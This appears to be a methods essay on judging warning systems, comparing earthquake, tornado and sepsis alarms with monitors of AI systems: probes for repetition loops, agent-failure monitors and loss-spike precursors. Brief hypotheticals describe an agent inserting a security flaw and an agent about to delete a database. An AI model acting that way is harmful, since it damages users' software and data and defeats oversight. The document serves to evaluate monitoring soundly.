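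The lead time is 22 seconds when measured to the shaking in the city and −7 seconds when measured to the onset of the earthquake, because the alert comes 7 seconds after the earthquake begins. Both figures are correct. The system can warn the city without predicting the earthquake, so its success is no evidence for the precursors that seismologists have looked for.

Some AI monitors also give useful warnings after a failure has begun. If an agent inserts a security flaw into a program on Monday and the company releases the program on Friday, an alarm on Tuesday is too late to predict the flaw but early enough to prevent the harm. A developer who reports three days of lead time should state that it is measured from the alarm to the release.

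### Tornado warnings

Tornado warnings need a further convention, for tornadoes that had no warning. Suppose ten tornadoes strike, and forecasters warn of six of them an average of 20 minutes ahead. The mean lead time is 20 minutes over the tornadoes with advance warning. If the other four count as zero, the mean over all ten is 6 × 20 / 10 = 12 minutes. In general,

mean over all events = share of events warned in advance × mean lead time of those events

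A weather service that warned of every tornado 12 minutes ahead would also have a mean lead time of 12 minutes. Its forecasters would detect more tornadoes but give less notice of the ones they detected. The mean would not show this difference because it combines detection and lead time.

Brooks and Correia (2018), in *Long-Term Performance Metrics for National Weather Service Tornado Warnings*, measured the two factors separately for 1986 to 2016. The US National Weather Service warned of 26% of tornadoes before they formed in 1986 and 70% in 2011. The mean lead time of those advance warnings averaged 18.8 minutes, with no significant trend over the same years. Multiplying the factors gives an overall mean of about 5 minutes in 1986 and about 13 in 2011. The overall mean rose because forecasters warned of more tornadoes in advance, not because they warned earlier. Similarly, they were more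 likely to give advance warning of strong tornadoes than weak ones, but did not warn of them any earlier.

After 2011, the average lead time of advance warnings and the share of tornadoes they covered both fell. Advance warnings came an average of 15.6 minutes ahead in 2012–2016, and from 2013 on they covered only about half of all tornadoes. The Weather Service had shortened its default warning in 2012 and, in Brooks and Correia's interpretation of the data, had begun to put more weight on avoiding false alarms.

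Warnings issued while a tornado is on the ground are harder to classify. In 2016 forecasters warned of 50% of tornadoes beforehand, 14% during the tornado, and 36% not at all, so the detection rate was 50% or 64%, depending on whether late warnings count. Until October 2007 the official rule counted them as hits with a lead time of zero. Under that rule, a system that warned of every tornado just after it formed would have a perfect detection rate. Western University's *2025 Tornado Warning Performance Assessment*, which scores Canadian warnings, is more lenient. It accepts a warning issued before or during a tornado or within ten minutes of its start, so a warning could count as a hit even if it came after a three-minute tornado had ended.

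Since October 2007 the US National Weather Service has divided each tornado into one-minute segments. A segment's lead time is the time from the warning to that minute, or zero if no warning covered it. The service averages these times over each tornado's segments, and then over all tornadoes. Bewley, Brinson and colleagues (2025), in *Independent Evaluation of the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration's National Weather Service*, give the example of a tornado near Dallas on 13 December 2022. It was on the ground for 16 minutes, and the warning came 7 minutes after it touched down. Its lead time is zero by the old method and 2.65 minutes by the new one. One can reproduce the second figure by counting 17 segments, from minute 0 to minute 16. The first seven score zero and the other ten score 0 through 9, so the average is 45 / 17.

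The new method has some merit, since people at the far end of the path did have nine minutes' notice. But it mixes prediction with detection, and it gives higher scores to warnings for long-lasting tornadoes. If a warning went out at touchdown and the tornado stayed on the ground inside the warned area for an hour, the warning's average lead time would be 30 minutes, even though nobody had predicted the tornado.

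The Weather Service changed how it calculates lead time, but its dashboard and budget documents still define it as the time between the warning and the tornado's occurrence. Bewley and colleagues found that the new method has raised the reported figure by 0.85 minutes, or 12%, since 2017. That implies a mean of roughly 8 minutes by the new method and 7 by the old. Since 2011, the service has consistently missed its official goals of a 13-minute lead time and a 72% detection rate, which counts a tornado as a fraction if it had a warning for only part of its life. The service has usually met its third goal, a false-alarm ratio of 71% or less.

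NSSL's *2025 in a Flash* (2026) reports that the experimental Warn-on-Forecast System, which the Weather Service began using on a trial basis in 2025, has proved capable of lead times of up to two hours. That is a best case, so comparing it with the official 8-minute mean, which counts every missed tornado as zero, exaggerates the improvement. A fair comparison would use the system's mean over all tornadoes.

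### Usable lead time

A family that needs ten minutes to reach a shelter gains little from eight minutes' notice. The usable lead time is what remains after the response:

usable lead time = lead time − time needed to respond, or zero if the response takes longer

Response time includes receiving the alarm, deciding whether to believe it, and acting. It is a mistake to subtract it from the average lead time, because usable time cannot go below zero. If two families each need ten minutes to respond, and one tornado comes 4 minutes after its warning and the other 36 minutes after, the first family has no usable time and the second has 26 minutes. Subtracting ten from the mean lead time of 20 minutes would wrongly suggest that both had time to respond. The share of events with enough lead time, here one in two, is more informative than the mean.

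With AI systems, the response time depends mostly on whether a person has to be involved. Suppose a monitor flags an agent 30 seconds before it would delete a database. A program that suspends the agent within a second has 29 seconds to spare, but an engineer who needs five minutes to read the log would be too late. If the program suspends the agent while the engineer reads, 30 seconds is enough warning, but every false alarm then interrupts the agent.

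### Warnings of text loops

The repetition loops of De Negri and colleagues are a convenient failure for testing lead time, because each loop has a definite first token. They call their protocol PREWARN, short for *pre-onset warning evaluation*. It needs a monitor that scores every token as the model writes it, a set of responses in which someone has marked the onset of each failure, and a limit on errors. It has three steps:

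1. Set the threshold on one set of responses so that it respects the limit, which for loops is a false-alarm budget of 5% in the main results.
2. Run the monitor on a separate test set without changing the threshold, and note the first token in each response that reaches it. This token is the first alarm.
3. Compare each first alarm with the onset. An alarm before the onset is a warning, and one at or after it is a detection.

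The paper then reports three measures: the detection rate, the share of flagged loops in which the first alarm came before the onset, and the median distance from the first alarm to the onset. Late alarms keep their negative lead times instead of being set to zero, so a monitor that is usually late has a negative median. The median leaves out loops that had no alarm, so it is meaningful only alongside the detection rate.

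The language model Claude Sonnet 5 read each response that had reached the token limit, decided whether it was looping and quoted the text where the loop began (the onset). A human reviewer then checked each verdict in the test sets. Reviewers rarely overturned a verdict, but on Apertus they moved about a quarter of the onsets. In ten of 139 looping Apertus responses, Claude had placed the onset 380 to 1,250 tokens later than the reviewer did. Placing the onset too late makes a monitor look better than it is, because alarms from inside the loop then count as warnings.

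The main monitors were linear probes. A probe takes the numbers that one layer of the language model computes for each token, multiplies them by learned weights, and turns the sum into a score between 0 and 1. The authors trained the probes to give high scores from 256 tokens before the onset onwards. For comparison they included a rule that reads only the length of the response and fires at the last permitted token. Besides Apertus they tested small models from the Llama and Mistral families:

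| | Apertus | Llama | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loops in the test set | 116 | 284 | 315 |
| Probe: AUROC | 0.9994 | 0.9986 | 0.9916 |
| Probe: share of flagged loops with the first alarm before the onset | 66% | 59% | 26% |
| Probe: median first alarm | 172 tokens before the onset | 137 tokens before | 108 tokens after |
| Length rule: AUROC | 0.9990 | 0.9988 | 0.9995 |
| Length rule: median first alarm | 3,276 tokens after the onset | 2,958 tokens after | 3,688 tokens after |

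The probes raised an alarm on at least 99% of the loops in each model, so the medians cover nearly all of them. On Apertus and Llama, most first alarms were warnings, a share well above the 25% and 34% that random alarms would achieve. On Mistral, the probe mainly detected loops that had already started.

AUROC does not reflect this difference, because it is computed from the highest score in each response, wherever that score occurs. The length rule can never warn of a loop, since it fires only when the loop has used up the whole response, yet its AUROC is above 0.998 on all three models and higher than the probe's on two. Keeping only the highest-scoring token of each response removed almost every early warning and left AUROC unchanged. Across 27 ways of training a probe, the ranking by AUROC on one dataset agreed only weakly with the ranking by coverage of the 256 tokens before the onset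 on another. The agreement was 0.33, where 1 means identical order and 0 means no relation. Using coverage for both rankings raised it to 0.94.

A second type of probe shows that more flags do not necessarily mean more warning. De Negri and colleagues added small trainable components to the layers that the probe reads. On Apertus, this raised the share of tokens flagged in the last 256 before the onset from 19% to 52%, but the share of loops with a first alarm before the onset rose only from 66% to 70%. Many of the new flags came more than a thousand tokens before the loop, so this probe seems partly to pick up the likelihood that a response will go wrong at some point. Such a signal can produce a long lead time without indicating when the loop will start.

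Lead time also depends on the kind of prompt. The ordinary probes for Llama and Mistral still flagged almost every loop on prompts from two sources that were kept out of training, competitive programming and medical reasoning. But only 20% of the first alarms for Llama and 12% for Mistral came before the onset. An operator who measures lead time on mathematics questions therefore cannot assume it will hold for medical ones.

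Every lead time in the table depends on where the paper places the onset. It uses the first token of the passage that the model goes on to repeat, although a reader could only see the loop once the passage began again. If the repeated passage were 150 tokens long and the onset were placed at the start of its second appearance, the median alarm on Apertus would come 322 tokens early instead of 172. On Mistral it would come 42 tokens early instead of 108 late, and the same probe would appear to predict loops. The paper's choice is the strict one, and anyone comparing its figures with those of another paper should first check where that paper places the onset.

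A lead time of 172 tokens lasts about three and a half seconds if the model writes 50 tokens a second. That is enough time for a program to stop or redirect the model, but not for a person. The study has not yet tested acting on the alarms. If the aim is only to save computing, predicting a loop before it starts makes little difference. On Mistral the typical loop runs for nearly 3,700 tokens after its onset, so a detector that fires 108 tokens in can still prevent about 97% of the wasted tokens.

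### Agents: counting back from the end

Huang and colleagues had no marked onsets for their agent monitor, PrefixGuard. Their records show only whether each run succeeded, so they measure lead time back from the end of the run, as a share of its length:

lead = (last step − step of the first alarm) / last step

A failed run without an alarm counts as zero lead, as a missed tornado does. The agent that failed to restore picture messaging had its first alarm at step 13 of 20, so the lead was 7 / 20 = 35%. The lead, averaged over the monitor's different windows, ranged from 15% to 39% across the four benchmarks. With these leads, the monitor detected 56% to 93% of failures at a nominal false-alarm budget of 10%. It slightly exceeded that budget on one benchmark, τ²-Bench, where it raised alarms on 11% to 13% of successful runs.

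Even when missed runs count as zero lead, a method with a high detection rate can have a short mean lead. A simple statistical method that looks for unusual patterns of actions detected every failed run on three of the benchmarks, but its mean lead was only 4% to 8% of the run. In a typical τ²-Bench run of about 15 steps, that is roughly one step. PrefixGuard's lead depends on its prediction window. On τ²-Bench, a version that predicts failure within three steps detected 99.7% of failed runs with a mean lead of 16.5%. A version that predicts failure at any later time detected 87.8%, with a lead of 55%.

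The longer lead time may not reflect better foresight, because every task in the test set also appears in the training set. A monitor that predicts eventual failure can therefore learn which tasks usually fail and raise an alarm before the agent has done anything wrong. Performance on unfamiliar tasks has not been measured.

The more basic problem is that an agent can make its fatal mistake long before its run ends. *Monitoring Web Agents Without Internal Signals* (Pan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that had to set a due date in January 2030. At step 8 it clicked "Previous Month" instead of opening the list of years. It never recovered, and the run ended at its limit of 30 steps. An alarm at step 20 would have a lead of a third of the run by PrefixGuard's formula, although it would come 12 steps after the mistake. The paper's own monitor crossed its threshold at step 8, which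 is a lead of 73% by the same formula but gives no warning before the mistake.

Pan and colleagues use a stricter timing rule. A language model marks the first serious error that the agent never corrects, and an alarm counts only if it comes at or after that step and before the run ends. With thresholds that stopped at most 20% of successful runs, their best monitors caught about 44% of failed runs on each of two benchmarks. The rule measures only detection, so a monitor that always warned before the error would score zero.

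To compare agent monitors, a developer has to decide what an alarm is for. Lead time should be measured to the end of the run if the alarm is meant to save computing, and to the mistake itself if the alarm is meant to prevent it. In the second case someone has to locate the mistake, and the result is uncertain. When humans and the language model both marked the errors in 150 failed runs, their choices were within one step of each other in 80% of cases.

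### Models that read the doctors' reactions

Hospitals use software to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The Epic Sepsis Model, from the health-records company Epic, estimates a patient's risk from the electronic record, which includes both the patient's condition and the staff's response to it. When a doctor who suspects sepsis orders a blood culture or a lactate test, the model can use that order in its estimate.

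In 2024 Fahad Kamran and colleagues tested how much the accuracy of an early version of the sepsis model depended on when it made its predictions (results cited by De Negri and colleagues). Over all its predictions, the model had an AUROC of 0.87. This fell to 0.62 when the researchers kept only predictions made before the patient met the formal criteria for sepsis. It fell to 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, when they kept only those made before staff had first ordered a culture, a lactate test, antibiotics or fluids. The overall score was high largely because it included predictions made after staff had already suspected sepsis.

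Every order was already in the record when the model read it, so a check for data from the future would have found nothing wrong. *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut* (Yang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of about 42.9 million hospitalisations that shows how informative such traces of clinicians' activity are. Models that saw only administrative data and the care team's activity, with no vital signs, laboratory results or notes, came close to the published performance of models that read the full record. But these traces are missing before anyone has become suspicious, which is when a warning would be most useful.

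The fall from 0.87 to 0.47 is an imprecise measure of the doctors' influence. Yang and colleagues point out that cutting off the later predictions also changes which patients and moments remain, and the earlier ones may be harder to predict. An updated version of the model did much better. Its AUROC was 0.82–0.92 in the ordinary evaluation and 0.80–0.90 when the evaluation stopped at the first order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture, if that order came before the patient met the criteria. The two models were not evaluated identically, but the early model's failure is a reason to run this test on each version rather than to dismiss the newer one.

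Nobody records the moment a doctor becomes worried, so researchers who measure how far an alarm preceded the doctors have to use a stand-in, such as a note, a test order, a first treatment or a diagnostic code. The measured lead time depends on which they choose. Codes and complication grades can lag behind the first suspicion by days, which are then counted as part of the model's lead time. Yang and colleagues suggest that independent reviewers go through each record in order, seeing only what was available at each point, and mark when the patient's decline first became recognisable. An alarm before that moment is a prediction, and an alarm after it but before the staff reacted is a detection.

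AI developers can run into the same problem. If engineers turn on extra logging when a training run seems to be going wrong, a monitor that reads the logs can learn to detect the extra logging, which only shows that the engineers were already worried.

### Loss spikes in training

Training runs have a well-defined failure of their own, the loss spike. The loss measures how badly a model predicts its training text. It normally falls slowly, but sometimes it jumps, and a bad jump can ruin the run. In *K2-Horizon* (2026), the K2 Team at the Institute of Foundation Models, part of a university in Abu Dhabi, describes the training of six models, the largest with 375 billion parameters. It defines a spike by comparing the loss with its recent median:

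*z* = (loss − recent median) / (1.4826 × median distance from the recent median)

The factor 1.4826 puts the denominator on the same scale as a standard deviation. A spike begins when *z* exceeds 5 and ends when *z* has stayed below 2 for three steps. This rule gives each spike an exact onset, though a different threshold would move it.

The team then tested the gradient norm, the overall size of the correction that the training algorithm computes at each step, as a possible precursor. For each of the largest model's two training phases, the team estimated how the odds of a spike at a given step depended on the gradient norm in earlier steps, allowing for recent spikes and restarts. An increase of one standard deviation during the previous ten steps multiplied the odds by 1.9 in the first phase and 1.8 in the second. Increases 11 to 100 steps earlier made no measurable difference.

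*K2-Horizon* reports a rise in the gradient norm up to ten steps before a loss spike, but does not call it an independent warning, because a rise so close to the onset may already be part of the spike. If the gradient norm is simply the first quantity in which the spike becomes visible, the rise is a detection. It looks like a prediction only because the spike is defined by the loss, which changes later.

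It would also have been a weak warning. In the first phase, spikes began at about one step in 2,500 on the path that led to the final model, so even with the odds almost doubled, a spike at any particular step would still be very unlikely. The team's existing monitor would not have had time to use the warning either. It reads the loss every 30 minutes and rewinds the run to a saved checkpoint when the loss has stayed high for ten steps. Ten steps pass much faster than that. If they took 30 minutes, the run's 450,000 steps would have lasted more than two and a half years. A program that checked the gradient norm at every step could react in time, but the team could usually manage without a warning, since rewinding undoes the damage, though some work must be repeated.

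One episode suggests that the conditions for a spike can exist before the gradient norm rises. At around step 199,555 the loss shot up to about 18, roughly twenty times its usual level, and the team went back to the checkpoint from step 199,500. Of the six attempts that reached step 199,538, five spiked there or within the next few steps. The run passed this point only after the team went back to step 196,000. Something in the model at step 199,500 apparently made a spike likely some 40 steps later. If so, there was something to detect at that point, but across the run the gradient norm carried no information that early.

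## Comparing a warning with chance

An alarm unrelated to an AI system's failures can still have a high detection rate and a long lead time. Suppose the monitor on a company's AI service sounds at random, on average once every 30 days. The company counts a breakdown as predicted if any alarm sounded in the 60 days before it. The company can then report that the monitor predicted 86% of breakdowns, an average of 39 days ahead.

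### The score of pure noise

The 86% comes from the chance of silence. On a given day the monitor stays silent with probability 29/30, so it stays silent for 60 days running with probability (29/30)^60, or about 13%. If it can sound at any moment instead of once a day, the figure is e^(−60/30) = e^(−2) = 13.5%. All other breakdowns have at least one alarm in the 60 days before them. For a mean gap *g* between alarms and a window *w*,

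share of failures "predicted" = 1 − e^(−*w*/*g*)

To find the lead time, start at the beginning of the 60-day window and wait for the first alarm. The average wait is 30 days. In 13.5% of cases it is longer than 60 days, and those waits average 90 days, because a random alarm that has been silent for 60 days is still 30 days away on average. The average wait *m* in the remaining cases must therefore satisfy

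30 = 0.865 × *m* + 0.135 × 90

which gives *m* = 20.6 days. The earliest alarm comes 60 − 20.6 = 39.4 days before the breakdown. A longer window improves both figures, although the monitor stays the same:

| Window before the failure | Failures "predicted" | Mean lead of the earliest alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 21% | 3.6 days |
| 30 days | 63% | 17.5 days |
| 60 days | 86% | 39.4 days |
| 90 days | 95% | 64.7 days |

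The 60-day windows after the alarms cover 86% of all days, which is why they contain 86% of breakdowns. Alarms unrelated to the failures will, on average, catch a share of failures equal to the share of time their windows cover. A detection rate therefore means little unless the developer also reports the share of time covered.

Adding up the lengths of overlapping alarms overstates the share of time they cover. Kagan (1996), in *VAN earthquake predictions*, found this mistake in earlier tests of VAN, the Greek method based on electrical signals in the ground. The VAN group had issued 29 predictions in 1,065 days. If each lasts 22 days, they add up to 638 days, or 60% of the period. But random alarms of that number and length would overlap and cover only 1 − e^(−0.6) = 45% of it, and the real ones covered 42%. A test that uses 60% overstates the success expected by chance and makes VAN look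 worse than it was.

### How many hits are enough

Suppose that alarms cover 30% of the time and ten failures occur. Alarms unrelated to the failures would catch three of them on average. The chance of catching exactly *k* is

(10 choose *k*) × 0.3^*k* × 0.7^(10−*k*)

and adding this up for *k* = 6 to 10 gives 0.047. By the usual 5% standard, six hits would count as evidence against luck, while five would not, since luck produces five or more 15% of the time. Zechar and Jordan (2008), in *Testing Alarm-Based Earthquake Predictions*, give this binomial test as the simple way to check a single alarm rule.

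The number of hits required depends on how much time the alarms cover. Four out of ten are enough at 10% coverage, but nine are needed at 50%. The random monitor with the 60-day window covers 86% of the time, so it has a 23% chance of catching all ten breakdowns. No result on ten breakdowns could show that a monitor with that much coverage has skill.

The test assumes that failures are independent and equally likely at any time. AI failures often come in groups, for example when one bad software update breaks several products within minutes. If the ten failures were five such pairs, the chance of six or more lucky hits would rise from 0.047 to 0.163.

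With enough failures, even a tiny advantage over chance will pass a significance test. Suppose a monitor's alarms cover 30% of the time and catch 330 of 1,000 failures. The p-value, the probability of doing at least that well by luck, is about 0.02, yet the monitor catches only a tenth more failures than random alarms would. Riedel (1996), in *Statistical Tests for Evaluating Earthquake Prediction Methods*, therefore recommends estimating how many times better than chance a method is, and using the smallest value consistent with the data. He suspected that many earthquake prediction schemes would be statistically significant but economically useless.

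### The Molchan diagram

Seismologists plot the same comparison on a Molchan diagram, described in Molchan's *Space-Time Earthquake Prediction* (2008). The horizontal axis is τ, the share of time and space under alarm, and the vertical axis is *n*, the share of events that the alarms missed. A method that never raises an alarm is at the top left (τ = 0, *n* = 1), and one whose alarm is always on is at the bottom right (τ = 1, *n* = 0). Random alarms lie on the straight line between these corners, and a method has skill if it lies below the line. The monitor that covered 30% of the time and caught six failures out of ten is at (0.3, 0.4), below the line, which is at *n* = 0.7 for that coverage.

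Kagan rejects plotting misses against false alarms because one permanent alarm for the whole region would have no misses and no false alarms.

There are two common ways to express the distance from the line:

- **Probability gain**, (1 − *n*) / τ, is the detection rate divided by the share under alarm. It equals 1 for random alarms and 0.6 / 0.3 = 2 for this monitor.
- **Probability difference**, 1 − *n* − τ, is the detection rate minus the share under alarm. It equals 0 for random alarms and 0.6 − 0.3 = 0.3 for this monitor.

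Probability gain can be very large when the alarms cover very little. A method that covers 0.1% of the time and catches one of ten failures has a gain of 100 from a single hit, but its probability difference is only 0.099. For this reason, *ANADEF* (2026), which presents a new earthquake alarm, calls the difference the more resilient measure.

*A paradigm for developing earthquake probability forecasts based on geoelectric data* (2019) sets a stricter standard than the binomial test. It calculates the smallest significant probability difference at each level of coverage and requires a method to exceed the largest of these values. For ten events at the 5% significance level, that threshold is about 0.31, so the monitor with a difference of 0.30 would narrowly fail.

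If a monitor produces a score, each threshold gives a point on the diagram, and the points form a curve. The area above the curve is the area skill score, which averages 0.5 for random alarms and is 1 for perfect ones. When failures are rare, it is almost identical to AUROC.

The diagram also requires a decision about how to measure space. *Integrating Artificial Intelligence and Geophysical Insights for Earthquake Forecasting* (2025) describes two options, which are to count every square kilometre equally or to weight each place by its number of past earthquakes. Suppose a permanent alarm covers the 10% of a country where 60% of its earthquakes occur. With equal weights, the alarm has a probability gain of 6. With weights from past earthquakes, it covers 60% of the country's expected earthquakes, so its gain is 1. The second score is fairer because anyone with a map of past earthquakes could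 have issued the alarm.

The choice of reference can decide whether a method appears to work. Zechar and Jordan tested forecasts from a ten-year experiment on earthquakes of magnitude 5 and above in California, using a smoothed map of past earthquakes as the reference. One forecast used pattern recognition to capture changes in seismic activity. Another was the US Geological Survey's national hazard map, which adds detailed information about faults. Neither did significantly better than the smoothed map.

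An AI company's incidents can also be concentrated in one part of its traffic. If 60% of them come from a coding agent that handles 10% of the traffic, a monitor that flags every run by that agent and no others has a gain of 6 over random alarms.

### A simple rule that passes the test

Earthquakes also cluster in time, which many tests ignore. In *Testing earthquake predictions*, Luen and Stark (2008) showed the effect with a deliberately simple rule. Whenever an earthquake of magnitude 5.5 or more occurs anywhere in the world, the rule predicts another at least as large within 21 days and 50 km. To avoid crediting the rule for ordinary aftershocks, they counted a hit only if no larger earthquake had struck within 50 km in the previous 21 days.

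They applied the rule to a global catalogue for 2000–2004. It produced 2,013 alarms and predicted 85 of the 2,013 earthquakes, about 4%. They then ran a common test, keeping the alarms fixed and randomly shuffling the dates of the earthquakes. In 1,000 shuffles, the alarms never predicted more than 48 earthquakes, so the p-value was below 0.001. The alarms covered at most 0.036% of the world's surface and time, which makes the probability gain more than 100.

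The rule passes because shuffling destroys the clustering that arises when some earthquakes soon set off others nearby. Any clusters in a shuffled catalogue are coincidental. The test also keeps the original alarms, although the rule would have issued different ones if the earthquakes had come on different dates. The test correctly shows that earthquakes are not scattered at random in time, but seismologists already knew that. A researcher who had attributed the same alarms to a reading of radon or ground current could easily have concluded that the reading predicts earthquakes.

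Luen and Stark list published claims that relied on similar tests. In 1987, Wyss and Burford reported that a prediction for Stone Canyon, California, had a less than 5% probability of coming true by chance. Their calculation assumed that earthquakes occur independently and at a constant rate. In 1999, Kossobokov and colleagues claimed to have predicted four of five earthquakes of magnitude 8 or above, with a p-value below 1%. They allowed for some regions having more earthquakes than others, but not for earthquakes clustering in time.

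Luen and Stark recommend keeping the earthquake record unchanged and comparing the predictions with those of a simple rule. They liken this to judging a meteorologist against the rule that if it rains today, it will rain tomorrow. If the simple rule issues too many alarms, the tester can toss a biased coin after each earthquake and issue an alarm only on heads.

### The dispute over VAN

In one published test of VAN, chance did better than VAN's score in about 99.9% of cases, so VAN appeared far worse than random. Riedel's explanation is that the test probably included aftershocks that VAN had not tried to predict. A chance model that leaves out clustering can therefore make a method look worse as well as better.

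Kagan took 28 predictions from 1987 to 1989 and checked them against a Greek earthquake catalogue, using rules that the VAN group had recently updated. He counted seven successfully predicted earthquakes. To estimate what chance would produce, he shuffled the dates of the earthquakes a million times and got an average of 3.26 hits. He then removed apparent foreshocks and aftershocks, using a lighter and a heavier filter, and dropped predictions that came soon after an earlier one. Finally, he tested a rule of his own that uses no electrical measurements and declares an alarm near every earthquake of magnitude 5 or more.

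| Test on the Greek catalogue | Earthquakes predicted | Expected by chance | Probability of doing as well by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| VAN, all eligible earthquakes | 7 | 3.3 | 3.6% |
| VAN, light removal of foreshocks and aftershocks | 6 | 2.5 | 3.3% |
| VAN, heavier removal | 3 | 2.1 | 35% |
| Alarm after every earthquake | 7 | 2.2 | 0.4% |

The heavier removal made such a difference because four of VAN's seven hits were earthquakes from a single burst, between 18 May and 6 June 1988 and within about 20 km of one another. With a US catalogue instead of the Greek one, VAN had six hits and a p-value of about 10% to 12%. Kagan added that VAN's rules had at least six adjustable settings and that the group had changed them after the events, which he thought should in principle disqualify any of these results.

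In *Reply to “VAN earthquake predictions”*, Varotsos and Lazaridou (1996) of the VAN group argued that Kagan had omitted successful predictions, chosen an arbitrary minimum magnitude and wrongly accused them of changing the rules afterwards. They also argued that equal numbers of hits did not mean equal skill, because his simple rule predicted almost nothing but aftershocks, while most of VAN's successes were main shocks.

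Aceves, Park and Strauss (1996), in *Statistical evaluation of the VAN Method using the historic earthquake catalog*, found a result more favourable to VAN for the same years. They based their chance model on earthquakes from 1960 to 1985 and counted successful predictions instead of predicted earthquakes. By this count, 67.9% of VAN's predictions succeeded, compared with an average of 37.2% for random sampling (p ≤ 0.06%). Removing aftershocks hardly changed this, but with another model of aftershocks the success rate fell to 48.0% and the p-value rose to 7.96%.

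The objection about main shocks is a good one because predicting a main shock is more useful than predicting an aftershock. A fair test would compare VAN with a clustering rule on main shocks alone, with both given the same share of time and space under alarm. But the result would be hard to settle from this record, because researchers disagree about which shocks to remove and even about which predictions succeeded. The record is also so small that three or four earthquakes could change the verdict. Kagan concluded that any real connection must be weak, and Jackson and Kagan later rejected the claims altogether in *VAN method lacks validity* (1998).

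### What the reference forecast should contain

Random alarms are the weakest possible reference for judging a warning. The reference forecast should include everything people already know about when and where failures occur, including how often they happen, which systems they affect and whether one tends to follow another. It should also use any simple measurement that is already available. We can conclude that a new signal adds information only if it predicts failures better than this forecast.

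Karlov and Kravatskiy (2026), in *What Can a Time Series of Loss, Weight Norm, or Neuron Activation*, asked whether they could use the record of a model's training loss to predict a spike in the loss within the next 500 training updates. They trained small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to add numbers modulo 97.

Their new method, MG, takes short stretches of the recent loss and measures how many independent directions they vary in. They compared it with *roughness*, a much simpler quantity:

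roughness = standard deviation of the step-to-step changes in log loss / standard deviation of log loss

The threshold for each method was chosen on one set of training runs, with a limit on false alarms, and then kept fixed on new runs. In the new runs, MG warned of 22 of the 23 spikes and roughness warned of all 23. Each method raised 2.44 false alarms per 10,000 updates.

MG easily beats chance. By the noise formula, random alarms at 2.44 per 10,000 updates would precede about 1 − e^(−0.122) = 11% of the spikes, or two to three of the 23. But this result is no reason to prefer MG to roughness. Simply tracking the lowest recent loss also caught all 23, with slightly fewer false alarms. A difference of one spike does not prove that roughness is better, but anyone proposing the more complicated method needs to show an advantage.

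Karlov and Kravatskiy compared 21 versions of such rules, and six of them caught every spike. None used only the number of updates so far and the time since the last spike. A rule that did would be the counterpart of Luen and Stark's, and would show how much of the success comes from the timing of spikes alone. The K2 team, whose training runs were much larger, partly addressed this by accounting for recent spikes when it estimated whether the gradient norm gave any warning.

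De Negri and colleagues compared their probes for repetition loops with six simple rules based on the length of the response, its repetitiveness or the model's confidence. None of the rules gave early warning much more often than random alarms did. On Llama, for example, the best rule raised its first alarm before the onset in 36% of the loops it flagged, compared with 34% for random alarms and 59% for the probe.

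The probe therefore beats the obvious rules, but it should also be compared with a length rule that fires earlier. On Apertus and Llama, loops usually begin after a typical healthy response has ended, so a probe could give early warning partly by detecting that a response is unusually long. The length rule in the study fires only at the last permitted token, which is too late to test this. A better rule would raise an alarm at an earlier fixed token, chosen so that only 5% of healthy responses reach it.

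### How often an alarm is right

A monitor can do far better than chance even if most of its alarms are false. At Apertus's base rate of 3.2% in the main test set, a monitor that flags every loop and 5% of the healthy responses would raise 32 correct alarms and about 48 false ones per 1,000 responses, so 40% of its alarms would be correct.

On the programming and medical prompts that De Negri and colleagues had kept out of training, only 0.2% of Apertus's responses looped. With the same detection rate and false-alarm rate, the monitor would raise two correct alarms and about 50 false ones in 1,000 responses, so only about 4% of its alarms would be right. An engineer who had learned to trust the monitor on the first set of prompts would be badly misled on this one.

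A convenient way to do this calculation is with odds:

odds that an alarm is right = odds of a failure × (detection rate / false-alarm rate)

The second factor is 1 / 0.05 = 20 for this monitor. At a base rate of 3.2%, the odds of a failure are about 1 to 30, and an alarm raises them to about 20 to 30. At a base rate of 0.2%, the odds are 1 to 499, and an alarm raises them to 20 to 499. Even a monitor that catches every failure needs a false-alarm rate about as low as the base rate for half of its alarms to be right.

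The Molchan diagram gives the same result, since the chance that an alarm is right equals the base rate times the probability gain. At the lower base rate of 0.2%, 5.2% of responses have an alarm, so the gain is 1 / 0.052 = 19 and the chance is about 4%. *Earthquake forecasting* (Gertsik, Kelbert and Krichevets, 2013) estimates such probabilities directly. It divides a region and period into cells, then takes the cells where the precursor had a given value and calculates the share in which an earthquake occurred.

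De Negri and colleagues' monitors did better than this example on the unfamiliar prompts because their false-alarm rates there were below 1%. At a 1% false-alarm rate, about one in six alarms would be correct, even if the monitor flagged every loop. An operator should measure both the base rate and the false-alarm rate on the kind of prompts the monitor will be used on.

### Scores for rare failures

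Most skill scores tend to be lower for rarer failures, partly because some scores depend directly on the base rate. Ferro and Stephenson (2011), in *Extremal Dependence Indices*, give an invented example with a detection rate of 55% and a false-alarm rate of 5%. At a base rate of 10%, 1,000 cases contain 55 hits, 45 misses and 45 false alarms. Gilbert's threat score, which divides the hits by the sum of all three, is 0.38. Raising the base rate to 30% while keeping the other two rates the same raises the threat score to 0.49, although the forecasts are no more skilful.

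The other reason is that rare events are usually harder to forecast. Ferro and Stephenson examined 6,266 forecasts of six-hour rainfall at Eskdalemuir in Scotland. As they raised the amount of rain that counted as an event, the detection rate and the false-alarm rate both fell towards zero. Scores such as Peirce's, which subtracts the false-alarm rate from the detection rate, then fall towards zero too. It can be hard to tell which of two forecasting systems is better when both score so close to zero.

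Ferro and Stephenson's solution is to measure how quickly the detection rate falls. Their extremal dependence index is

EDI = (log *F* − log *D*) / (log *F* + log *D*)

where *D* is the detection rate and *F* the false-alarm rate. It is close to 0 for random forecasts in a large sample and 1 for perfect ones. In the invented example it is 0.67 at both base rates, because it depends only on *D* and *F*. A second version, the symmetric index or SEDI, gives the same score if the scorer swaps events and non-events:

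SEDI = [log *F* − log *D* − log(1 − *F*) + log(1 − *D*)] / [log *F* + log *D* + log(1 − *F*) + log(1 − *D*)]

The following table shows EDI for a hypothetical monitor that raises exactly as many alarms as there are failures. Its detection rate is proportional to *b*^0.2, where *b* is the base rate, so EDI approaches two-thirds as failures become rarer. This is close to the limit that Ferro and Stephenson found for the Eskdalemuir forecasts.

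| Base rate | Detection rate | Threat score | Peirce's score | EDI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 63% | 0.46 | 0.59 | 0.75 |
| 1% | 40% | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.69 |
| 0.1% | 25% | 0.14 | 0.25 | 0.68 |
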